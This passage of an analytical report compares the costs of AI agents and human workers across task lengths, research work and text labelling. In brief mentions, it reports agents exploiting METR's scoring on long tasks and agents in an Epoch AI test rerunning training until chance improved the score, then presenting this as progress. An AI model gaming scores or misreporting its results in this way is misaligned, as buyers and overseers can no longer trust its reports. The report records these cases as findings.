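The ratio reaches 1 when *t* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*a*). Because this formula uses the logarithm of the price, a tenfold price cut adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3, half-lives to the length of the longest task that the AI can do more cheaply. Doubling the horizon, *h*, doubles that length.

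In Stakenborg's main example, an agent costs $17.60 per hour-equivalent and a person costs $150 an hour. The agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is five hours. The break-even task is then 15.5 hours long. A tenfold price cut raises this to 32 hours, and doubling the horizon raises it to 31. Horizons doubled about every seven months in the data that Ord used. At that pace, waiting seven months for better models raises the break-even length about as much as a 90% price cut.

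Beyond the break-even point, the cost of AI labor rises steeply with task length. In the full version of Stakenborg's model, which adds some oversight and the rising cost of re-reading a long history, AI costs 0.50 times as much as a person for an eight-hour task, 1.37 times as much for 16 hours and 40.5 times as much for 40 hours. An 80-hour task needs 65,536 attempts and costs $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person.

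The figure of 65,536 attempts assumes that the buyer restarts the whole task after every failure. A buyer who checks the work along the way can restart from the last good point and would need far fewer. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into pieces would cut the AI's cost from 4.3 times the human price to between 1 and 2 times. The costs in the same model suggest a bigger improvement. A two-hour task costs $94, so twelve of them, with 11 handovers at $15 each, come to about $1,290, or 0.36 times the human price. Splitting only works if the task divides cleanly and somebody can tell whether each piece is right, which is much easier for software than for a business strategy.

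Checking makes price cuts matter even less. If a check takes 20% of the time a person would need for the task, the ratio becomes (*a*/*w* + 0.2) × 2^(*t*/*h*), and the break-even length in Stakenborg's example drops from 15.5 hours to 8.3. The tenfold price cut adds about three hours instead of 16.6. Even if the agent were free, the break-even length would be 11.6 hours.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

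Later analyses of METR's data found that success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a fixed half-life predicts. They used a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *κ*:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

This is the half-life model when *κ* = 1, but if *κ* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator for these costs, puts *κ* at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans, and reports that the two curves fit the available data about equally well.

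At *κ* = 0.7, an AI with a five-hour horizon needs about 20 attempts at a 40-hour task instead of 256. In Stakenborg's example without checks, the break-even length rises from 15.5 hours to 25. Price cuts also have more effect, and the tenfold cut raises the break-even length to 71 hours instead of 32.

Short tasks look worse under the Weibull curve, though, which matters to anyone hoping to skip the checking. Under the half-life model, an agent with a five-hour horizon is 99% reliable on tasks of about four minutes. Under the Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.7, that task length falls to about 40 seconds.

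Ord accepted in early 2026 that the risk of failure probably does decline during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a success curve can't establish this. If every task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are riskier than others, the average curve flattens just as it would if the risk declined, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the less risky ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

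Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. For a given success curve, two runs would both succeed less often if the risk of failure fell within each task than if it stayed constant. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the test pointed to a risk that doesn't fall. In the newer data, that result disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks with directly timed human work. The test also relies on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with task length.

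So the evidence for a falling risk is weak. The estimate of 20 attempts for a 40-hour task is 1 divided by the average success rate, which is correct only if all tasks of that length are equally hard. If a few are easy and many are nearly impossible, retrying all of them costs far more, as in Huang's example. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, so many tasks probably are either easy or nearly impossible for the agent. A buyer would therefore gain more from learning which long tasks the agent can do than from buying more attempts.

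### Checking only some of the work

Both formulas include the cost of checking every attempt. A company could check less if it knew which results were likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used their READY method, from Scale AI, to measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability.

They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the agent searches a patient's records to decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then gives a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. The company accepts verdicts above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. If *s* is the share accepted without review, *g* the share of those that are right, and *v* the share of reviewed cases that end up right:

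reliability = *sg* + (1 − *s*)*v*

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified for a target of 76% only if its reliability was at least that high with 95% confidence. Nobody reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed a value of 90% for *v*.

On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right about equally often, in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems, and its policy sent 10.9% of cases to review, but it did not qualify because its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target.

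Suppose that a reviewed case costs the full $400 of human work and every case costs $2 in AI charges. Sonnet 5 would then cost about $120 per case and GPT-5.4 about $159, for ratios of 0.30 and 0.40. A person doing every case would cost $400 and, on the same assumption, be right 90% of the time. The estimated reliability was 85.6% with Sonnet 5 and 82.8% with GPT-5.4, so the buyer saves money partly by accepting more errors. (Comparisons at one target are noisy, because a system that uses few confidence values may have to overshoot. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3 at the same accuracy, but ended up more reliable than the target required.)

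The saving shrinks quickly as the reliability target rises. At a target of 85%, each of the 16 systems needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases. No system could exceed 90% reliability, because the reviewers were right only 90% of the time and no system did better on the cases it handled without review.

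## Does AI lose its cost advantage as tasks get longer?

In the half-life model, long tasks are expensive because agents fail at them more often, while the agent's price per hour-equivalent stays the same. But that price may also be changing, because newer models use more tokens to complete longer tasks. If token costs grow faster than task length, the best agents will become more expensive relative to people, and METR's time horizons will include work that AI can do but few buyers would pay for.

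Most of the evidence comes from METR's tests on software tasks, and two analyses of it disagree. Toby Ord found in December 2025 that the hourly cost of agents seemed to be rising and that some agents already cost as much as people. A 2026 reanalysis found that recent agents cost about 3% as much as people, with no upward trend. The reanalysis is more convincing for METR's tasks, mainly because Ord's method counts an agent's whole budget limit as its cost, even when the agent spends much less.

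### METR's early cost figures

METR's first cost figures appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues valued human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. They concluded that agents could cost much more per task and still compete with experts. The 80% figure leaves out failed runs and dates from when the best models had time horizons of around 50 minutes.

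METR's later tests let agents use more tokens. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein said the limit was about 8 million tokens per task. He said that even on the longer tasks, running an agent was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person, though he expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because METR's software used more tokens per action with that model, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

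### How Ord calculated an hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

METR's total spending can't be used for this calculation. METR wants to know the best each model can do, so it keeps agents running until more spending stops helping. The total is just enough to reach that level for some models and many times more than enough for others.

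Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon an agent reaches against the spending limit per task. METR draws each curve from one set of runs. For each spending limit, it counts every run that had not finished within that limit as a failure and recalculates the horizon.

Both axes are logarithmic, and doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on one diagonal line. For each agent, Ord drew the diagonal that just touches the curve. The agent's hourly cost is lowest at the point of contact, which Ord calls the *sweet spot*. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. Ord also marked a *saturation point*, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord says the choice of 1% is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves flatten.

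The table gives some of the hourly costs that Ord read off the chart. The cost ratios use his figure of $120 an hour for human labor.

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Cost ratio | Higher hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | 0.003 | $13, where its curve flattens | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | $13, for 45-minute tasks | 0.11 | $120, for two-hour tasks | 1.0 |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | 0.33 | $350, for 90-minute tasks | 2.9 |

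Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a sweet spot of $0.40 an hour, so the agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 to $40. Extra spending on GPT-5 quickly loses its value. Lengthening its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours raises the budget from about $10 to $240, which is 24 times the money for 2.7 times the horizon.

Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from growth in spending that can't continue, and practical uses of AI will fall further behind the published horizons.

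Ord's analysis covers only a few models, and it plots hourly cost against horizon instead of release date. A bigger problem is that METR apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, which was unusually expensive. Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower, and warned against putting much weight on the finding that these agents cost as much as people. OpenAI's newer models also account for much of the apparent rise in hourly costs, so the doubts about their prices weaken that conclusion too.

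### What the reanalysis measured

The reanalysis used METR's public data on individual runs. It estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens and divided that cost by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it then selected the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, this means tasks of about 95 to 155 minutes.

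For recent frontier models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost in these runs was about 0.03, and it did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The best agents used more tokens per task because the tasks were longer, and a person would have cost more for those tasks too.

The reanalysis also asked how much progress would slow if buyers refused to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost. It estimated two probabilities for each task length *t*, and multiplied them:

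chance of an affordable success = (chance of success at length *t*) × (chance that a success at length *t* costs less than the cap)

A model's *affordable horizon* is the length of the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing while staying under a cost cap, set as a fraction of the human cost. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks of a given length, and 90% of those successes stay under the cap, that chance is 63%. The reanalysis tried caps from 1/4 of the human cost down to 1/32, which is about $9 for a two-hour task at $143.61 an hour. Affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months at every cap, and also with no cap. The tighter caps excluded some models, so the trends for those caps are based on fewer data points.

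This is stronger evidence than the 3% median because it also limits how much failures can cost. If a buyer stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost and half the runs succeed, each success costs at most 1/16 of the human cost, or about 6%, including the cost of failed runs.

### Why the methods disagree

Ord divides the budget needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon, while the reanalysis uses what agents spent on tasks of that length. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but GPT-5 needs a budget cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

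The gap arises because METR fits one curve to results from tasks of every length, so successes on tasks of four hours or more raise the estimated horizon even when it is under two hours. A low cap turns those successes into failures, which lowers the estimate.

Suppose an agent spends $2 per hour of equivalent human work on each task it completes. It has a two-hour horizon but sometimes completes eight-hour tasks, which cost $16 each. A $4 cap per task doesn't affect its successes on two-hour tasks but eliminates those on eight-hour tasks, so its measured horizon falls below two hours. Restoring the full horizon requires a $16 cap. Ord's method then divides $16 by two hours to get $8 an hour, four times the agent's actual hourly spending.

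Ord's method inflated costs more in METR's data. On the updated data, it gave hourly costs of $5 to $59 across models, which was 9 to 64 times the median amount spent on successful tasks near each model's horizon. Because the inflation varies so much between models, it could also create an apparent trend where there is none.

Even by Ord's method, the highest hourly cost in the updated data is about half the price Ord used for human labor. The reanalysis ends each curve at a slightly different point (95% of the model's full horizon), but that can't explain a drop from $350 to $59. Better price estimates and newer data probably account for most of it.

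A buyer would pay something between the two figures, because the $1.29 leaves out failed runs and the $10 cap is more than most successful runs use. If half of the attempts at a 90-minute task succeed and each failure uses the full $10, each success costs about $11.29 (treating the median as an average). A person at $120 an hour would charge $180, so the cost ratio is about 0.06. That is about nine times the ratio for successful runs alone, but the AI is still far cheaper, not counting the cost of checking its work.

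### Does the 3% figure hold up?

Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that need few tokens, which would make the median success cheaper than typical work of the same length. To test this, the reanalysis repeated the calculation at each model's 80% time horizon. Most attempts succeed there, so the calculation leaves out less of the work. Cost ratios stayed well below 1, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive.

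Including the failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, and barely changed most of the others. There was still no upward trend. If half of the runs succeed and a successful run costs 3% as much as the human, a failed run would have to cost about 32 times as much as a successful one before the AI's own cost matched the human's.

The token price estimates are rougher. METR's data give total tokens without separating input from output, so the reanalysis used the simple average of the two prices. That average can be far too high for a typical agent. In the 90-minute example at the start of this report, 1.5 million tokens would cost $18 at the average Opus 5.5 price instead of $1.31, because nearly all of them are cached input. The size of the error depends on how METR counts text that the software sends repeatedly. METR had recorded exact costs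 for a few tasks, and the approximation was reasonable on those.

An error of the same size for every model would change the 3% but not the trend. But the error may vary. Reasoning models write more text, which companies bill at the higher output price. If output makes up a growing share of the tokens, a simple average understates the costs of newer models relative to older ones and could hide a rise. Wider use of caching would have the opposite effect.

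Both analyses also compare models that ran in different agent software, and METR warns that comparing the models' token use directly can be misleading. The 2.5-fold spread between agent programs mentioned earlier could hide a modest trend in costs, but it is too small to hide a large one.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours, the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Removing 16% of the successes while keeping their costs raises the cost per success by about a fifth. The median could rise more if cheating takes fewer tokens than honest work.

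The human cost in the ratio could matter more than any of these. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on changes to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a buyer's alternative is an employee who is that much faster, a cost ratio of 0.03 becomes 0.15 to 0.54 at the same hourly pay. The gap should be smaller on METR's standard tasks, which need little background knowledge. METR estimates human times for some tasks because it has no reliable timings. If those estimates are too high for the longest tasks, they make AI look cheaper than it is on the tasks most relevant to the dispute.

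### Ord's replies

Ord discussed some of these issues with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose ideas inspired the reanalysis. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separated two reasons for rising token bills: a model may be doing a larger job, or it may cost more relative to a person doing the same job. Only the second reduces the AI's cost advantage, and Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind.

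Greenblatt also pointed out that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, not the best it could do on a small token budget. METR tells its agents their token limit, so an agent with millions of tokens may leave its answer until late. Some curves therefore jump at the end, when a reminder prompts the agent to submit. An agent that knew from the start it had only a tenth of the tokens might have submitted sooner.

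Ord accepted this point but noted that OpenAI's newer models did not always beat their predecessors, and that at some horizons the older model was cheaper. He also said that a new model could do better at every budget and still have a more expensive sweet spot and saturation point, even per hour. This is possible for the saturation point, but the hourly cost at the sweet spot can't rise in that case, because the new model could reach at least the same horizon on the old model's sweet-spot budget.

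Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises a different objection, which holds even if Ord's figures are right. It notes that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability then falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up and models learn to reason in fewer tokens. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 matched the score of o4-mini, released eight months earlier, with about 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million and at about a third of the cost.

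At that pace, even o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human price of $120 in about six to eight months. High costs at release would therefore delay the use of AI without preventing it. Epoch AI adds that part of the decline may come from measuring it with benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The strongest models of late 2026 came out after both analyses. The available cost comparisons for them don't sort tasks by length, but they show that a higher token price doesn't always mean a higher cost per task. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's token prices are 2.5 times those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same, and it scored slightly higher. On a broader set of tests, it performed about as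 well as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost more, because its savings in tokens didn't offset the higher price.

Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If every AI attempt at a task fails, the buyer saves no money, however little each attempt costs.

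Ordinary company work may have similar problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. The extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But if horizons on real work are anywhere near that short, most jobs are much longer than them, and the cost of failures matters more than the 3% figure for tasks that agents can do.

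### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would run several generations of models on the same tasks in the same agent software, with a range of budgets that the agents know in advance. The researchers would record the actual charges, including cached input, and divide the total spent on all attempts by the number of genuine successes. If Ord is right, the cost per success at each model's own horizon should rise as a share of the human cost from one generation to the next. If the reanalysis is right, that share should stay flat or fall.

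The same runs would show how much performance improves with extra spending. METR (2026) suggests measuring this as an *elasticity*, the percentage improvement in performance for each 1% increase in spending. Ord's sweet spot has an elasticity of 1, and the saturation point has an elasticity of 0.1. If newer models keep an elasticity near 1 up to longer task lengths, they can take on longer tasks without becoming more expensive relative to people.

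The results would also need wide error margins. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, for example, had a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Dividing a fixed budget by each end of that range gives hourly costs that differ by a factor of almost five.

The hardest data to collect are human completion times for tasks longer than 16 hours, where METR considers its current horizon measurements unreliable. At the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues used, timing one engineer on one 40-hour task would cost about $5,700, and METR would need many of these timings.

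## At what budget do people become the better buy?

The cost ratios in the last section come from tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much research and engineering work has no fixed end point. An engineer can usually make a program a little faster, for example, so the buyer has to decide how much improvement to pay for. On work like this, agents tend to produce more improvement than people on a small budget and less on a large one.

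METR points to two earlier benchmarks in which people start behind AI agents but overtake them as time or money increases: RE-Bench (2024), METR's own set of AI research tasks with continuous scores, and PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. RE-Bench's cost curves exclude the computing used to run experiments, which can be a large part of the total cost.

### The apple-picking model

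*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the search for improvements to picking apples from a tree. A robot is cheap to run but can reach only the lower apples, while a person can reach them all. The robot picks more apples per dollar at first, but once the low apples are gone, spending more on it yields almost no more apples.

Let *λ* be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let *A* and *P* be the money spent on agents and on people, and let *α* and *β* be the rates at which that money finds apples. Then:

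share of apples left = *λ* × e^(−*αA* − *βP*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*βP*)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the possible improvements to a program. For every $1,000 spent on them, agents find about 10% of the remaining improvements they can reach, and people find about 1% of all the remaining improvements.

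| Budget | Agents alone find | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| $13,500 | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| $34,300 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| $68,600 | 30.0% | 49.6% |

At a budget of $34,300, agents and people do equally well. Doubling that budget improves the agents' results by one percentage point and the people's by more than 20. So running an agent that does a month's worth of human work twice doesn't produce two months' worth.

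Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026, agents could improve well-optimized algorithms as much as a professional could in about a week, though in another passage they put it at around a month. They call the evidence very loose. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

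The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. People can work faster with AI help, one discovery can make others easier to find, and a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit both people and AI.

### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

In July 2026, METR proposed using the crossing point to measure an agent's ability. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which spending on human effort starts to give more improvement than spending the same amount on the agent. In the example above, it is $34,300.

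To find the budget at which people become the better buy, researchers compare two curves. The first shows the AI agent's best result so far against total spending on tokens and experiments. The second shows their estimate of how much improvement the same money would buy from people starting at the same point. A continuous score gives more information per run than a pass-or-fail result, so researchers need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

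A sensible buyer would switch to people well before the horizon. The time to switch is when the next dollar buys as much improvement from people as from the agent, which is where the agent's curve has flattened to the slope of the human one. In the apple-picking model, this happens when spending on the agent reaches:

(1/*α*) × ln(*λ*(*α* − *β*) / ((1 − *λ*)*β*))

In the example, people become the better buy at $13,500. By then the agent has found 22.2% of the improvements. Finding them with people alone would have cost $25,100, so the buyer has saved $11,600, which METR calls the *cost saving*. On a chart, the cost saving is how far the human curve must move sideways to become tangent to the agent's curve.

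A buyer who keeps spending on the agent up to $34,300 saves nothing, because people would have produced the same result for that amount. METR agrees that the cost saving better reflects an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to describe and estimate.

### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The model is tiny by current standards, but some of the ideas carry over to larger ones. In an earlier analysis of the contest, METR noted that developers of much larger models had adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun.

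To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who reported spending about 142 hours on six records. Those records together gave a 9.8% speed-up, so each 1% took about 14 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record. Those estimates were about 37% too low on the six records with reported hours, so METR scaled them all up. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which METR rounded to $2,500.

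To plot the agents' curves, METR ran six models once each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 processors and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently.

Training times vary slightly even with the same code, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress by luck alone. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%.

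If Opus 4.8's run used the full $10,000, the agent cost 2.7 times the $3,750 that people would have charged for the same 1.5%. But making the agent cheaper would hardly lengthen its horizon, because even if it had found the same 1.5% for free, people would catch up at $3,750, only $450 above the measured horizon. A much longer horizon requires an agent that can find more improvements.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the agent found by timing the steps of its own training runs. One rejected change, which stopped updating part of the model just before it reached the target, was tuned too closely to this contest. METR's horizons include the rejected changes. Without them, Opus 4.8's gain is about 0.9%, which people would deliver for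 $2,250.

### How the human estimate changes the result

The human cost is the least certain number in the test, and METR recalculated the horizons with two alternatives.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The $14,400 is more than METR allowed the agent to spend, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found little more. Both agents' curves rise early and then flatten, so cheap human labor overtakes them during the early rise, while expensive labor needs a large budget to catch up with an agent that has nearly stopped improving.

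METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low. The estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported for an average record. Including those hours could roughly double the human cost and put Opus 4.8's horizon somewhere between $3,300 and $14,400. METR also left out what the contributors spent on computing, but this matters much less because it was at most about $320 per record, compared with $3,600 of labor.

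The results also depend on which record the agents start from. The March 2026 record already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones for the agents to find. With an older record, the models may have learned from their training data what people did next. METR set aside an earlier batch of runs after one model wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. It found no sign that any model had information about records later than the March one, but couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest.

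The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested these models on a related task, in which agents had to reduce the number of training steps instead of the training time. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between a standard method and the human record, and Opus 5 closed 53.6%, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. The newest models would therefore probably have longer horizons on METR's test as well.

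Fable 5 still had diminishing returns, making half of its progress in the first day and the other half over the next week or so. No model invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's account doesn't include a dollar cost for the runs, but Fable 5's best run used eight H200 processors for 8.7 days. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $5,000 before token charges. The full cost of the result is higher, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

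### People working with AI

METR's test compares agents working alone with an estimate of human labor, but a buyer can also pay for people who use AI. METR expects people with AI to beat both agents alone and people without AI if they choose well when to use it, though it notes that AI assistance has sometimes made people less productive.

In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, this saves about $540 of labor, so Fable 5 is the better buy if it adds less than that to the AI and computing bill. The pilot doesn't measure the savings over working without AI, because both groups had it.

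### Can agents invent a new method?

Speeding up an existing program gives an agent many small improvements to look for. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder task: inventing a method for improving a trained language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor-hours, worth thousands of dollars. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

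Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at equal training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, then presented the results as progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A buyer would have to pay an expert to check such claims.

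Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of its result, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, not just having one. Owen and Bye don't say what the human method cost to develop, so the test can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon. It also covers only one invention, and agents might do better on another.

Agents did much better when they could score many ideas quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Opus 4.8 try to reduce unwanted behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

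Each agent cost about $4 an hour in tokens, about 3% of the $150 an hour for a human researcher. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost $128 in tokens, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the processors used for training.

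But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Eight hours is also a small budget, and agents would be expected to lead at that size anyway. A study of whether people would overtake the agents would need to give the researchers more time and the same chance to test and revise their ideas.

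### If the curves never cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent starts ahead and people catch up at a larger budget. In the apple-picking model, there is no horizon when agents can reach every apple and pick more per dollar than people do, because they stay ahead at every budget.

METR says that if this became true across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many definitions, including those in several AI companies' safety policies. Researchers could then measure agents as they measure people, by the cost of each 1% improvement. If a 1% speed-up cost $500 with an agent and $2,500 with people, the cost ratio would be 0.2 at any budget.

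Agents could become the better buy at every budget much sooner for some kinds of work than for others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and agent software, where trying an idea is cheap. They expect agents to do less well at the initial training of large models, where finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

A test with a limited budget can't prove that the curves never cross. An agent that was still ahead at $10,000 would have a horizon above $10,000, but people might overtake it at $50,000. METR estimates that human work on the whole NanoGPT contest cost about $250,000, so testing agents at the full human budget would cost about 25 times as much as METR's longest runs, even on this small problem.

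## How has the ratio changed since 2020 in different kinds of work?

AI has become much cheaper relative to people for work that stays the same. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The ratios researchers record on real work have fallen more slowly, mainly because people switch to stronger models when they come out. In text labelling, the ratio of AI cost to human cost fell only from about 0.03 in 2023 to about 0.013 in 2026.

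### Labelling text

Text labelling means sorting texts into categories, such as hateful and harmless comments. Researchers need thousands of labels to train and test software, and they often pay crowd workers a few cents for each. The costs of AI and crowd workers are easy to compare across years because both can be expressed as a price per label.

The earliest estimate comes from a 2021 paper by a different Wang and colleagues, cited in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026). They cut labelling costs by 50–96% by having people redo only the model's lowest-confidence labels, which implies ratios of 0.04 to 0.50. *CrowdAgent* (2025) gives the human price from the 2021 paper as 11 cents per 50 tokens, about the length of a tweet.

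The best-known measurement came two years later, in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023). They gave ChatGPT and highly rated workers on MTurk, Amazon's crowd-work site, the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about politics and the moderation of online content. ChatGPT cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk, and its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average.

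Gilardi and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the choice of trained research assistants, and they measured accuracy only on texts where two assistants agreed. This method can't show whether ChatGPT was better than trained assistants, and it leaves out the most ambiguous texts. ChatGPT's accuracy also varied widely across the four sets of texts, from 59% to 83% on whether a text was relevant.

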